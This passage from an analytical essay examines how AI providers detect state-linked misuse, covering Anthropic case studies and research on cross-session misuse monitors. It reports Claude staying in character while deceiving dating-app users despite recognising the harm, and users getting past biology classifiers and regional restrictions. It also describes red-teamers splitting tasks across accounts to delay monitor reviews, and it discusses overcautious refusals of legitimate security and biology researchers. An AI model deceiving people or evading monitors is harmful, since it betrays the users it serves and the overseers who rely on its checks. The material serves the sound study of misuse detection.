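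The buyer had also used a virtual private network to reach Claude from Russia, where Anthropic does not offer it. This gave the company a reason to close the account regardless of what the user was buying. It is not evidence of a military purpose, because a schoolteacher in Moscow who uses Claude to plan lessons breaks the same rule. For example, in another case Anthropic linked nine accounts to a freelance team in Russia that was designing an armed drone swarm, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work.

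### Public research for restricted readers

The user in GTG-17003, working from China, spent dozens of sessions on directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with beams of energy instead of projectiles. One of these, a vehicle-mounted weapon that uses high-power microwaves against drone swarms, had become public knowledge only days earlier. The user tried to identify the device that generates the microwaves, the company that supplies it and the owners of that company, assigning probabilities to the candidates and revising them as the research went on. The user bought nothing and, as far as Anthropic reports, did not break into anything.

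The user also drafted public disclosure requests to a foreign military program office and tried to work out which weapons a foreign military had used in a recent exercise. The resulting documents included a 23-page report on that military's microwave programs, about 45 pages of appendices, and a checklist for monitoring the subject over the next twelve months. Anthropic describes the sources as public or commercial.

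Anthropic judged this to be "state-grade tradecraft", citing the breadth of the research, the use of more than a dozen databases, and analytical frameworks borrowed from Western intelligence agencies. I would put little weight on these signs if the user were anonymous, because a good think tank works much the same way.

The user's claimed job and the briefings' intended readers matter much more. The user claimed to be a defense intelligence writer who edited an internal publication and led a team of three, and asked for briefings intended for restricted circulation among senior leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, the military or state security.

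### Dating conversations that looked like role-play

GTG-15001, a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps, hid its deception from both its customers and the model. It advertised that the people on its apps were real. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found Claude playing more than 4,700 characters in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person. Roughly a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow customers on social media to make the apps seem authentic.

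The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and according to Anthropic the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". The studio did instruct the characters never to reveal that they were automated, but a companion app might include the same line for customers who know they are talking to software and don't want reminders. Whether the line is deceptive depends on what the customer believes, and the advertising had led these customers to expect real people. "Any" may be slightly too strong, since Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in a small number of the sampled conversations, including some in which a customer disclosed a serious illness.

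Comparing all 2.36 million messages would not have supplied the missing fact. A monitor would have found thousands of characters moving through the same stages of conversation, which could also be true of a popular companion app. An investigator would learn more by installing one of the dating apps and reading what users were promised. Anthropic also had developer documentation for the apps, which described features meant to mislead app-store reviewers.

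### What settled each case

| Case | What users asked for | Innocent reading | What settled the matter | Where that came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups, 2024 | Research on radar and think tanks, translation, debugging | Student, journalist or programmer | Microsoft already knew the groups' infrastructure | Outside intelligence |
| Peer Review | Searches on politicians, translation, debugging | Newspaper or software firm | Claims of reporting on protests to Chinese security services | Revealing documents |
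| Silver Lining Playbook | Federal offices, named people, consulting emails | Headhunter | Nothing fully; the emails fitted a known recruitment pattern | Adding up requests |
| GTG-27006 | Suppliers, quotes, tender documents | Purchasing department | Briefings on avoiding European trade controls | Revealing documents; the access violation separately justified a ban |
| GTG-17003 | Weapons, suppliers and their owners | Think-tank analyst | The user's stated job and readers | Self-description |
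| GTG-15001 | Role-play with customers | Companion app | The apps promised real people | Advertising and developer documents |

The companies explain how they found the 2024 groups, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses what first drew its attention to the accounts in the other five cases. The facts in the table may therefore have come to light only after an investigation had begun. Anthropic gives a hint about GTG-15001, noting that its general measures against account abuse often catch accounts from the reseller networks that the studio used. In some other cases, the companies credit outsiders. Anthropic found an account that produced Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and OpenAI began looking into a pro-Russian writer on African politics after a lead from Meta.

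In the six cases, only one conclusion was based mainly on adding up requests, and it was the least certain. This may partly reflect what companies choose to publish. A briefing about avoiding trade controls makes a more convincing story than two hundred slightly odd supplier searches, and a company may prefer not to reveal which patterns it looks for. The cases, like Anthropic's 832 banned accounts, also leave out people who escaped notice, perhaps because they never wrote anything revealing.

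Even so, the cases suggest using memory across sessions to apply one strong fact to all the sessions around it, rather than to add up many small suspicions. Once investigators have read the Moscow buyer's briefing, the request for a quote on magnetometers and the tender documents no longer look mundane. A monitor should therefore keep the few most revealing items from an account's history, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does. If it averaged suspicion over all sessions, a single briefing among 300 ordinary requests would hardly change the score.

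A revealing document can also mislead, because some users have legitimate reasons to share or request one. A sanctions investigator who obtained the Moscow buyer's briefing might paste it into Claude for translation, and a compliance trainer might ask for a fictional one. The surrounding sessions can again help distinguish these cases. The buyer's account held supplier emails and tender documents that matched the briefings, while an investigator's account would more likely contain notes on many unrelated companies.

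### An arms-control analyst with the same questions

Suppose an analyst at a research institute in Geneva is writing about whether governments should limit microwave weapons. The analyst wants to know what the newly disclosed weapon can do and, because any agreement would have to cover suppliers, which company makes its microwave source and who owns that company. This work routinely involves disclosure requests to military offices, long reports with appendices, and briefings for senior officials before a conference. The analyst might even ask about countermeasures, to judge whether the weapon is likely to start an arms race.

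Dozens of such sessions would show that the user has a professional interest in the subject, and this does rule out most of the service's customers. It doesn't reveal which profession. The odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the difficulty clear:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence from an intelligence writer ÷ chance of the evidence from a legitimate specialist).

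If the service has 20 legitimate specialists in these weapons for every state intelligence writer, the odds that a given user is an intelligence writer start at 1 to 20. If both groups ask the same questions equally often, the ratio of those frequencies is 1 and the odds don't change. The chance that the user is an intelligence writer stays at about 5%, whether the service has seen one session or sixty.

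The user's self-description can be added to the calculation. Suppose half of the intelligence writers at some point describe their job and readers as the GTG-17003 user did, and one in 1,000 legitimate specialists enters similar text, perhaps while translating someone else's. The fraction becomes 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500, the odds rise to 25 to 1, and the chance rises to about 96%. These figures are invented, but one sentence about the user's job can clearly be stronger evidence than months of research requests.

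Some of the analyst's questions might differ from the spy's. According to Anthropic, the GTG-17003 user wanted to reverse-engineer the weapon, develop countermeasures and compare it with Chinese systems. An arms-control analyst has no reason to copy a microwave source, so requests for design details would be evidence against an innocent purpose. Anthropic does not specify whether the user stated these goals or investigators inferred them. If investigators inferred them from the research alone, they could wrongly infer the same goals for the analyst.

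The self-description also worked only because of whom the user served. An analyst at the British defense ministry could truthfully claim to write restricted briefings on foreign microwave weapons for senior military leaders. The research and its possible military uses would be much the same, so the company, rather than a monitor, would have to decide which governments it is willing to help.

The GTG-17003 user also didn't have to mention the job. If the user had claimed to be an arms-control analyst, or given no description, the estimate would have stayed near 5%. At that rate, a company that banned everyone with that pattern of research would remove about twenty legitimate specialists for each intelligence writer.

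## Biology researchers whose purpose could not be settled

The user in GTG-17003 told Claude who would read the research on microwave weapons, which largely settled the purpose of the work. Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes five biology cases in which it found nothing as revealing. The users were working scientists, and most of their projects had an ordinary stated scientific aim, such as understanding a virus or finding a painkiller. Anthropic banned their accounts but wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because naming them could put them in danger. Outsiders therefore can't investigate the cases themselves.

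### A blocked grant application and a long conversation with weak models

Anthropic screens biology requests with a classifier, a small automated model that looks for dangerous content. In May 2026 the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for *gain-of-function* research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger biological property. In this case, the researchers wanted to study changes that would help the virus spread and escape the immune system. Such work could lead to better vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. Because chikungunya already circulates in nature, health authorities might mistake a deliberate release for an ordinary outbreak.

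The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. The subject and location together led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange related to the request. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Many were virologists, with ties to both civilian and military institutions.

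Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit the chikungunya group's research documents. These described the changes to the virus mostly as losses of function, whereas the grant application had proposed gains. A group might write this way to hide what it was doing, or because it had weakened the virus, which is a common step toward a vaccine, and the wording alone can't show which.

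In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how highly pathogenic avian influenza adapts to mammals and why it can cause severe disease outside the lungs and airways. Viruses of this kind have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between people. Claude drew on the scientific literature to help plan studies, analyze data, decide which experiments mattered most and edit the results.

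The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so the whole exchange took place on two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had given limited help, much of it clerical. The researcher seemed to work at a credible institution but had hidden their identity and location from Anthropic.

This research is worrying even if the researcher meant well. It could help scientists recognize a pandemic strain early, but someone could also use it to make one, and a laboratory accident could start an outbreak. A company can reasonably refuse to help anyone with work this dangerous, and then it doesn't need to know a particular user's purpose. Purpose matters more when refusing everyone would block too much useful science, as it might have in the other three cases.

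### Three projects that the classifier let through

The third case was another grant application, for a state-associated infectious disease laboratory to study orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The applicant proposed to find viral genes that shut down one of the body's defenses, and to confirm that removing such a gene makes the virus less harmful to mice. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The classifier was not triggered, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. But as Anthropic points out, knowing which genes defeat the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen them.

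The two aims are easy to confuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, summarized the application as a plan to alter the viruses to better evade immune defenses, nearly the opposite of what Anthropic described. If a physician can make that mistake about a published summary, a classifier that screens thousands of technical requests will probably make similar ones.

Much of Anthropic's suspicion came from the account, which belonged to a reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers had sent tens of thousands of messages through it in a few days, and its logins shared infrastructure with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. This is good evidence against the reseller but weak evidence about the scientist, who may simply have bought access from whoever was selling it. A cross-session monitor that treated the account as one person would have wrongly combined the customers'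 unrelated work into a single project.

In the fourth case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins from several groups of animals, and then software that generated and improved variants of them. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. This is plausible, because research on snake venom led to the blood-pressure drug captopril, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But the atlas also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis, and several countries control exports of related toxins because they could be used as incapacitating weapons.

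The researcher belonged to a state-supported program in a place where international assessments had raised concerns about this class of toxins. Anthropic also mentions that the researchers cited articles on the dual-use nature of protein design, which showed that they knew about the risk. That shouldn't count against them, because a conscientious scientist would read those articles too, and ignoring them would look worse.

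The researcher in the fifth case used Claude to redesign several toxins by computer, again mostly for therapeutic purposes and within a national research program. The work covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a hemorrhagic-fever virus that the World Health Organization treats as a priority threat. Claude also helped write quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral protein vague. This instruction is the most suspicious detail in the three cases, though scientists sometimes keep unpublished molecules secret to protect them from competitors or until they have filed a patent.

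The last two projects went ahead largely unimpeded, which Anthropic writes was "by design". It had built the classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were professionals working on new molecules. Many experts share the concern about novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, who thought the chief threat from AI was that it could help less-skilled people and states. A filter designed for that threat will miss much of what a trained virologist or toxicologist might do.

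### What the bans establish

In the two toxin cases, Anthropic says it banned the users because they were in regions where Claude is not available. It gives no specific reason for the bans in the other three cases, although it reports that users in these cases also got around its regional restrictions. It did not have to prove a harmful aim to ban anyone. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein told the New York Times, as Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. According to Volz, Anthropic chose caution because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences.

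As with the Moscow buyer, breaking a rule about regions is not evidence of a harmful aim. These five cases are therefore unsuitable for measuring a monitor's recall or precision, which requires knowing which cases were harmful. If developers label all five as misuse and train a monitor on them, it may just learn to flag virologists from certain countries. Anthropic has used what it learned from the cases to improve its safeguards, so the choice of labels could affect users.

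### Scientists who may not have known

Anthropic suggests that purpose is hard to establish partly because some researchers may not know the aim of their own work. Its example is Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet agency that developed biological weapons from the 1970s until the early 1990s, in violation of the treaty that bans them. Anthropic writes that the agency employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the overall goal. It relies on Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992 and described scientists who learned the agency's real purpose only after joining an inner circle.

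Other accounts support much of this. Slides from CISSM (2019), a security research center at the University of Maryland, describe layered cover stories. The outermost story was that an institute did civilian work, and about 15% of its work was civilian. Staff with more access were told that the institute was developing defenses against biological weapons. Only people with a special clearance were officially told that the work was offensive. At Vector, the main virus institute, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance.

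In 1974 the Soviet defense ministry offered the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and money to recruit 400 of the best researchers. His obituary in The Guardian (2001) reports that, even though he was the director, he realized he was part of a weapons program only after the laboratory was running.

But people without the clearance may still have guessed. The CISSM slides also quote Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, who thought that only someone very naive could have missed the work's purpose. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed had all attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the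 same. Those scientists evidently had some idea of what they were doing, and a reason to think it justified. Former weapons scientists also have an incentive to remember being deceived. Anthropic's claim of "most" is therefore hard to verify, but its argument only requires that some scientists really did not know.

If a Vector virologist who sincerely believed the institute was preparing for natural outbreaks had used a chatbot, even software that could detect any lie would not have flagged them. The people who directed the program had the harmful aim, and the virologist supplied components for their operation without knowing it existed. Reading more of the virologist's sessions would have given the chatbot company more evidence that this belief was sincere.

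This is a serious problem for any method that infers intent from what researchers write, even one that remembers every session. The comparison can also be taken too far. If a peaceful explanation is always compatible with a secret weapons program, no scientist can clear themselves by giving one. A virologist outside any such program would describe the work the same way, so the description is not evidence of guilt either. The company has to look for evidence elsewhere, and in these cases it looked mainly at institutions and countries.

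### Country and institution as evidence

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that a military institute's research is not necessarily part of an offensive program. The US military, for example, funds work on infectious diseases that could threaten its own troops. Koblentz added that the pathogens in Anthropic's cases circulate in various parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. To judge whether research belonged to a weapons program, he would want to know what the scientist had published, who funded the work, what the institution was connected to, and whether there was other evidence of an active program in that country. He thought it was impossible to tell whether these projects were connected to a weapons program.

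Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for biological defense, read Anthropic's report before its release and drew a much stronger conclusion than Anthropic did. He told the New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Weber believes that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons, and argues that AI companies should therefore deny those countries' researchers access to the most capable models.

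There is some support for that starting point. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. But it's a long way from a fact about a state to a conclusion about one of its scientists. Suppose a country has 50,000 biologists, of whom 500 work in a secret weapons program. Knowing only that someone is a biologist there, the chance that they work on weapons is

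500 / 50,000 = 1%.

Now suppose that military institutes employ 2,000 of these biologists, including 200 of the 500 weapons scientists. For a biologist at a military institute, the chance is

200 / 2,000 = 10%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how affiliation can be evidence and still be a poor basis for a verdict. The military connection makes the suspicion ten times stronger. But a monitor that flagged everyone at a military institute would be wrong about nine in ten of the people it flagged, and it would miss the 300 weapons scientists who worked elsewhere.

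A state that wants to hide its program has reason to increase that last number. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibek recalls being an army colonel who never wore his uniform and carried an identity document describing him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat. The agency gave all its military staff cover identities as ordinary scientists. A careful program probably wouldn't name a military institute in a grant application, so a company that relies on stated affiliations will tend to catch the less secretive institutions.

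Anthropic's one figure beyond individual cases comes from 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions," in which it found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic does not say how many were in each group. If "most" means more than half, at most about 17 had such potential. Even those were not necessarily connected to weapons, since vaccine research can have dual-use potential too.

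The sweep would be more informative if the company compared it with thirty days of activity from universities in Boston or London, which would presumably also include some worrying virology. If the proportion there were similar, a connection to one of these state institutions would add little to what the company already knew from the subject of the research. If it were much lower, affiliation would deserve more weight, at least as a reason to look more closely.

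Hiding from Anthropic is also ambiguous evidence. Koblentz told Gounder that it could reflect a desire for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons program, or ordinary scientists' wish to use the best research tools. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help as their American and European colleagues. The innocent explanation seems the better default, since the regional restriction applies to every scientist there. The vague progress reports in the toxin case are slightly more suspicious because the restriction doesn't explain them.

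Affiliation is a fair reason to open an investigation, especially when the research itself is dangerous, as it was with the chikungunya application. Klein told the New York Times that a military institution doing gain-of-function research was concerning, which is reasonable and stops short of an accusation. Using affiliation to decide that someone is a weapons scientist is much harder to defend, because people who are wrongly judged suffer for where they live or could find work. A company might still turn away many innocent scientists as a precaution if it thinks the alternative is a small chance of a pandemic, but it shouldn't count those refusals as misuse it has detected.

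### Whether a classifier can allow the benefit and prevent the harm

Anthropic argues from the two toxin cases that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields, so "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm." It concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users.

Anthropic's argument assumes that the same help can serve both medicine and weapons development, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Several countries tried to turn botulinum toxin into a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. But a classifier can do well on requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Hardly any legitimate project needs help loading a pathogen into a device that disperses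 it, and answering a question about a cholesterol test doesn't help a weapons developer. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier on Fable 5 to let through far more everyday health questions, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model. Anthropic's argument applies to research between these extremes, which includes the venom atlas.

The claim that intent is unreadable also holds up fairly well. Anthropic's investigators had a good deal of context in all five cases, including institutions, funding and account records, and still did not conclude that anyone intended harm. Anthropic writes that interactions like these "can provide clear warning signs of misuse" in context, but here the signs justified a closer look without revealing the purpose. The problem also extends beyond chat. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity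 Risk Landscape* concludes that safeguards will probably need more work before they can distinguish harmful from legitimate coding that involves biological AI models.

Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices, so its failure to stop experts' toxin projects doesn't show what a broader classifier could do. A broader one could have blocked both projects, but also the search for painkillers. This trade-off exists because medicines and poisons overlap, and Anthropic could have made the same argument if the two cases had never happened.

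A company can also give limited help instead of answering fully or refusing. In the avian influenza case, the classifiers left the researcher with weak models, which limited the help without requiring a judgment about intent. But a scientist trying to spot the next pandemic then gets the same weak help as someone trying to cause it. GovAI also recommends safeguards outside the AI model, such as mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening could catch some dangerous projects later, though a state laboratory that can make its own DNA would have less need to order it.

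Anthropic's preference for trusted users depends both on the limits of classifiers and on the assumption that checking a person's identity and institution will reveal more about their purpose than reading their requests. Life scientists can already apply for advanced capabilities through a verification program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Such a program can exclude anonymous resellers and lets the company ask about publications and funding, as Koblentz would. It would have had much more trouble with Biopreparat, where an applicant could have had a genuine doctorate, a job at an official pharmaceutical agency and a sincere belief that the work was for vaccines.

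## An experiment in monitoring across accounts

A verification program covers only the people who apply to it, so a provider has to detect operations by everyone else in its ordinary traffic. After the first alert about GTG-1002, investigators spent ten days tracing the accounts involved. Brown and colleagues tested whether software could connect such accounts during an attack. Their 2025 monitor kept the most suspicious prompts from a single user. Their new monitor, presented in May 2026 in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, looks for related requests from all users and doesn't require information about whether two accounts belong to the same person.

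To create an operation to detect, the researchers used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a specially prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. A weak model received the whole exercise and divided it among agents running a stronger model, GPT-5.2, each of which received only its own part. The weak model solved none of the exercises alone, but between 37% and 40% with the agents' help. In an early comparison, a monitor that checked one session at a time caught nearly every attack split into parts within one conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread over several accounts.

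### From a score to a review

Every request first goes to a single-session monitor, in this case GPT-4.1 mini, which scores it for suspicion from 0 to 1 based on the conversation so far.

A second model turns the same text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates for its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar coordinates, even if they share few words. The monitor groups nearby embeddings into clusters and summarizes each cluster by its center. To place a new request, it multiplies the request's embedding e by each center c, number by number, and adds up the results:

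similarity = e₁c₁ + e₂c₂ + e₃c₃ + …

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. A request at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a cluster center at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 to one at (1, 0), so the first cluster is the better match. If even the best match falls below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster.

If a service had sorted 30,000 earlier conversations into 500 clusters, comparing each new request with the cluster centers would take 500 comparisons instead of 30,000.

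Each cluster has a list of its suspicious entries, ranked by score and without duplicates. Most requests don't trigger a review. A reviewing model reads the evidence only if the new request scores high on its own, but not high enough for an outright refusal, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence. Enough evidence means that the cluster's few highest scores add up to more than a threshold and several earlier entries each exceed a minimum.

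Suppose the monitor adds the three highest scores and calls for a review when the total passes 1.4, provided that at least three earlier entries scored above 0.3. A single request needs 0.7 to trigger a review by itself. Four accounts then send these requests, with invented scores:

| Account | Request | Score | Sum of the three highest scores | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | List the services running on a server | 0.40 | 0.40 | No |
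| B | Test whether a saved login still works | 0.45 | 0.85 | No |
| C | Explain an error from the server's database | 0.50 | 1.35 | No |
| D | Copy a folder from the server to another machine | 0.55 | 1.50 | Yes |

No request comes near 0.7, but the fourth, from D, triggers a review because of the three before it. The reviewing model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to refuse D's request, after A, B and C have already received their answers.

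The total in the last row doesn't show that the four accounts are working together. Four system administrators at different companies could have sent the same requests in the same order. The reviewing model has to work out whether the accounts share a plan. Under its instructions, it should give more weight to a pattern across sessions than to repetition within one, and it shouldn't refuse merely because someone mentions vulnerabilities, bug bounties or capture-the-flag exercises.

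### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues mixed conversations from 50 attack tasks into recordings of AI agents fixing software and navigating websites. They used either 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one and repeated the test five times with fresh benign samples. Recall here is the share of operations in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which it refused anything.

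| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-session | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single-session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-session | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-session | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-session | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-session monitor did better in both mixtures. At the same recall, looking across accounts cut wrongful refusals by more than half (last two rows), which is probably the result that matters most to a provider.

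The single-session monitor also did much better here than in the early comparison, where it caught only a fifth of the distributed attacks. The generous definition of recall may explain part of the difference, because a monitor has many chances to refuse a request when an operation makes many of them. A single refusal wouldn't necessarily stop the operation, since the other accounts could carry on. The refusal would help most if it led to an investigation, as the first alert did with GTG-1002.

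Even the better monitor would refuse many innocent people. The paper's example of a 100-to-1 mixture has 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones. A false-positive rate of 1.47% would affect about 400 of the benign conversations. Even if the monitor also refused something in all 272 harmful conversations, nearly 60% of the affected conversations would be benign. At the setting with 85% recall, about 1,170 benign conversations would be affected. Misuse on a real service is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

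Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as the benign background grows very large. One likely reason is that a cluster's highest scores can rise but not fall as more requests arrive, unless the monitor removes old entries. If one in 100 harmless requests about servers scores above 0.45, a cluster of 100 such requests will contain about one, and a cluster of 1,000 will contain about ten. A popular subject can therefore trigger reviews through volume alone, and the reviewing model has to correctly classify the requests as harmless each time.

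The researchers also counted how many harmful steps an attack completed before the monitor refused one. With 100 benign conversations per harmful one, their measure for the slowest cases was 25.4 steps for the cross-session monitor, at the setting that caught 85% of operations, and 37.2 for the single-session monitor, at a setting that caught 68.3%. The paper describes this as catching attacks about 30% earlier. But the measure assigns each missed attack its full length, so a monitor that misses fewer attacks scores better even if it is no faster on the attacks both catch.

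Flagging an attack at the right time is difficult even when a monitor can read the whole operation in one transcript. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on such transcripts, and the better ones were good at telling which split-up tasks were harmful. But all 17 did poorly when they had to raise their first flag after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the attack was complete.

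Speed was less of a problem for ordinary users. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the reviewing model never saw them. The rest waited while it read the evidence. Brown and colleagues don't report whose requests these would be on a real service, but a large share would probably come from security professionals, because their requests tend to score higher and resemble those of attackers.

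### Two months of adversarial testing

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and they made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user identities. They found ways to delay a review. They also found that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long, which caused false alarms by making later, unrelated requests look more suspicious. In response, the researchers designed the final version to compare a request with several related clusters instead of only the closest one, and to remove duplicates and rank the evidence before the reviewing model reads it.

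The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though it was not designed to. People who write jailbreaks tend to reuse variations of the same attempt, even when they switch accounts, so their attempts fall into the same clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over roughly the first 8,000 tokens (word fragments a model processes) and then leveled off.

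The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model itself, and all 29 in which they split up a task within one conversation. These figures are hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, which the exercise can't provide because every participant was an attacker. A monitor that refused everything would have caught all 673 sessions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

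### No security researchers in the benign traffic

The biggest weakness of the experiment is its choice of benign users. They were fixing ordinary software or using websites, and none was a penetration tester, a computer security student or a researcher looking for vulnerabilities. The harmful conversations all came from security exercises. To make the test possible, Brown and colleagues adopted a policy that forbids capture-the-flag exploits and allows ordinary programming and defensive security work. They stress that they do not think real services should refuse such exercises.

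This is a reasonable way to build a test without attacking anyone, but it means the recall figures measure how well the monitor recognized disguised security work among other software work. That is useful, but the kind of work involved was the monitor's only evidence of an operation's purpose, and a student who practiced on the same exercise would have counted as an attacker. The reviewing model's instructions include a warning that the policy can cause harm by blocking legitimate defensive work, but the experiment didn't measure how often this would happen.

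Evidence from a different monitor suggests the false-positive rate could be much higher for security professionals. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it works on a session. At one fixed setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions but 5.73% of 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. Three language models that judged the text instead of the internal activity flagged at most 0.09% of the coding sessions and between 2.27% and 3.33% of the security requests.

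The comparison is imperfect because it compares whole sessions with single requests. A long session gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm, so this probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. But the security requests came from a test of wrongful refusals and may be harder to judge than everyday security work. If the false-positive rate of Brown and colleagues' monitor also rose tenfold, from 1.47% to about 15%, roughly one in seven conversations with security professionals would include a refusal.

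Monitoring across accounts also creates a risk that single-session monitoring does not. If a tester's request lands in a cluster that real attackers have already filled with suspicious entries, the tester faces a review, and perhaps a refusal, partly because of what strangers asked. The same request might have gone through a week earlier, before the attackers arrived.

### Linking sessions through shared files and servers

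Brown and colleagues cluster requests by topic. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, uses more specific connections. It represents each action an AI agent takes with a tool, such as reading a file or contacting a server, as a point in a graph. It can link two actions because they happened in the same session, because one used the output of the other, because their instructions were nearly identical, or because they involved the same file path, web address or server. A classifier then judges whether the resulting chains of actions are malicious.

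A shared server name can be much better evidence than a shared subject. Thousands of people ask about database errors, but very few ask about the database on one particular machine. FragBench therefore gives less weight to resources that appear often, such as the standard folder for temporary files. But accounts that share a target may have different aims. An intruder and the administrator trying to remove the intruder will both name the network's servers. The GTG-1002 accounts, however, worked on different targets, so the graph would have had to link them through something else, such as a server that the attackers used to collect stolen data.

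The attacks in FragBench are based on 24 real campaigns, including GTG-1002. In 13 of them, investigators directly observed attackers using a language model. Mehta and colleagues classify the evidence for the other 11 as weaker or unconfirmed. A few entries are not really campaigns, such as one based on a statistic about AI-written phishing emails. A language model split each attack into 4 to 16 pieces, and the researchers checked in an isolated test environment that the pieces worked together.

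Seven classifiers achieved overall F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Scores for individual campaigns varied far more. The best classifier scored 0.81 on GTG-1002 and only 0.06 on a North Korean campaign known as Operation Dream Job. Mehta and colleagues attribute the low score to the campaign's small size, since it had only 16 pieces in the data. F1 falls when harmful cases are rare, and the researchers tested each campaign against all the benign events. The classifier was about 95% accurate on Operation Dream Job, much the same as on the other campaigns. Because the campaign had so few malicious events, this accuracy implies that the classifier wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the benign events, and that these false alarms far outnumbered its correct detections.

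The benign sessions are also a weak test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented them, including their records of tool use, whereas the malicious records came from software that had actually run. In the first version, every benign chain had only one step, which made them very easy to tell apart from the malicious ones. The researchers fixed this and matched several other features, but they warn that some unmeasured difference may remain. A classifier could therefore score well partly by recognizing invented records. The benign themes included system administration and compliance auditing. These are closer to security work than fixing software bugs is, but they are not penetration testing.

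### Matching requests by learned intent

The components of an operation don't always resemble each other or appear in the same file. The people behind Nimbus Hub asked for the locations of federal offices and for help with face-swapping software, and an ordinary embedding would place those requests far apart. In *TwinGate* (April 2026), Sun, Li and colleagues tried to train a model to recognize that such requests can belong to the same operation. Their system uses only the text of the requests and no information about accounts.

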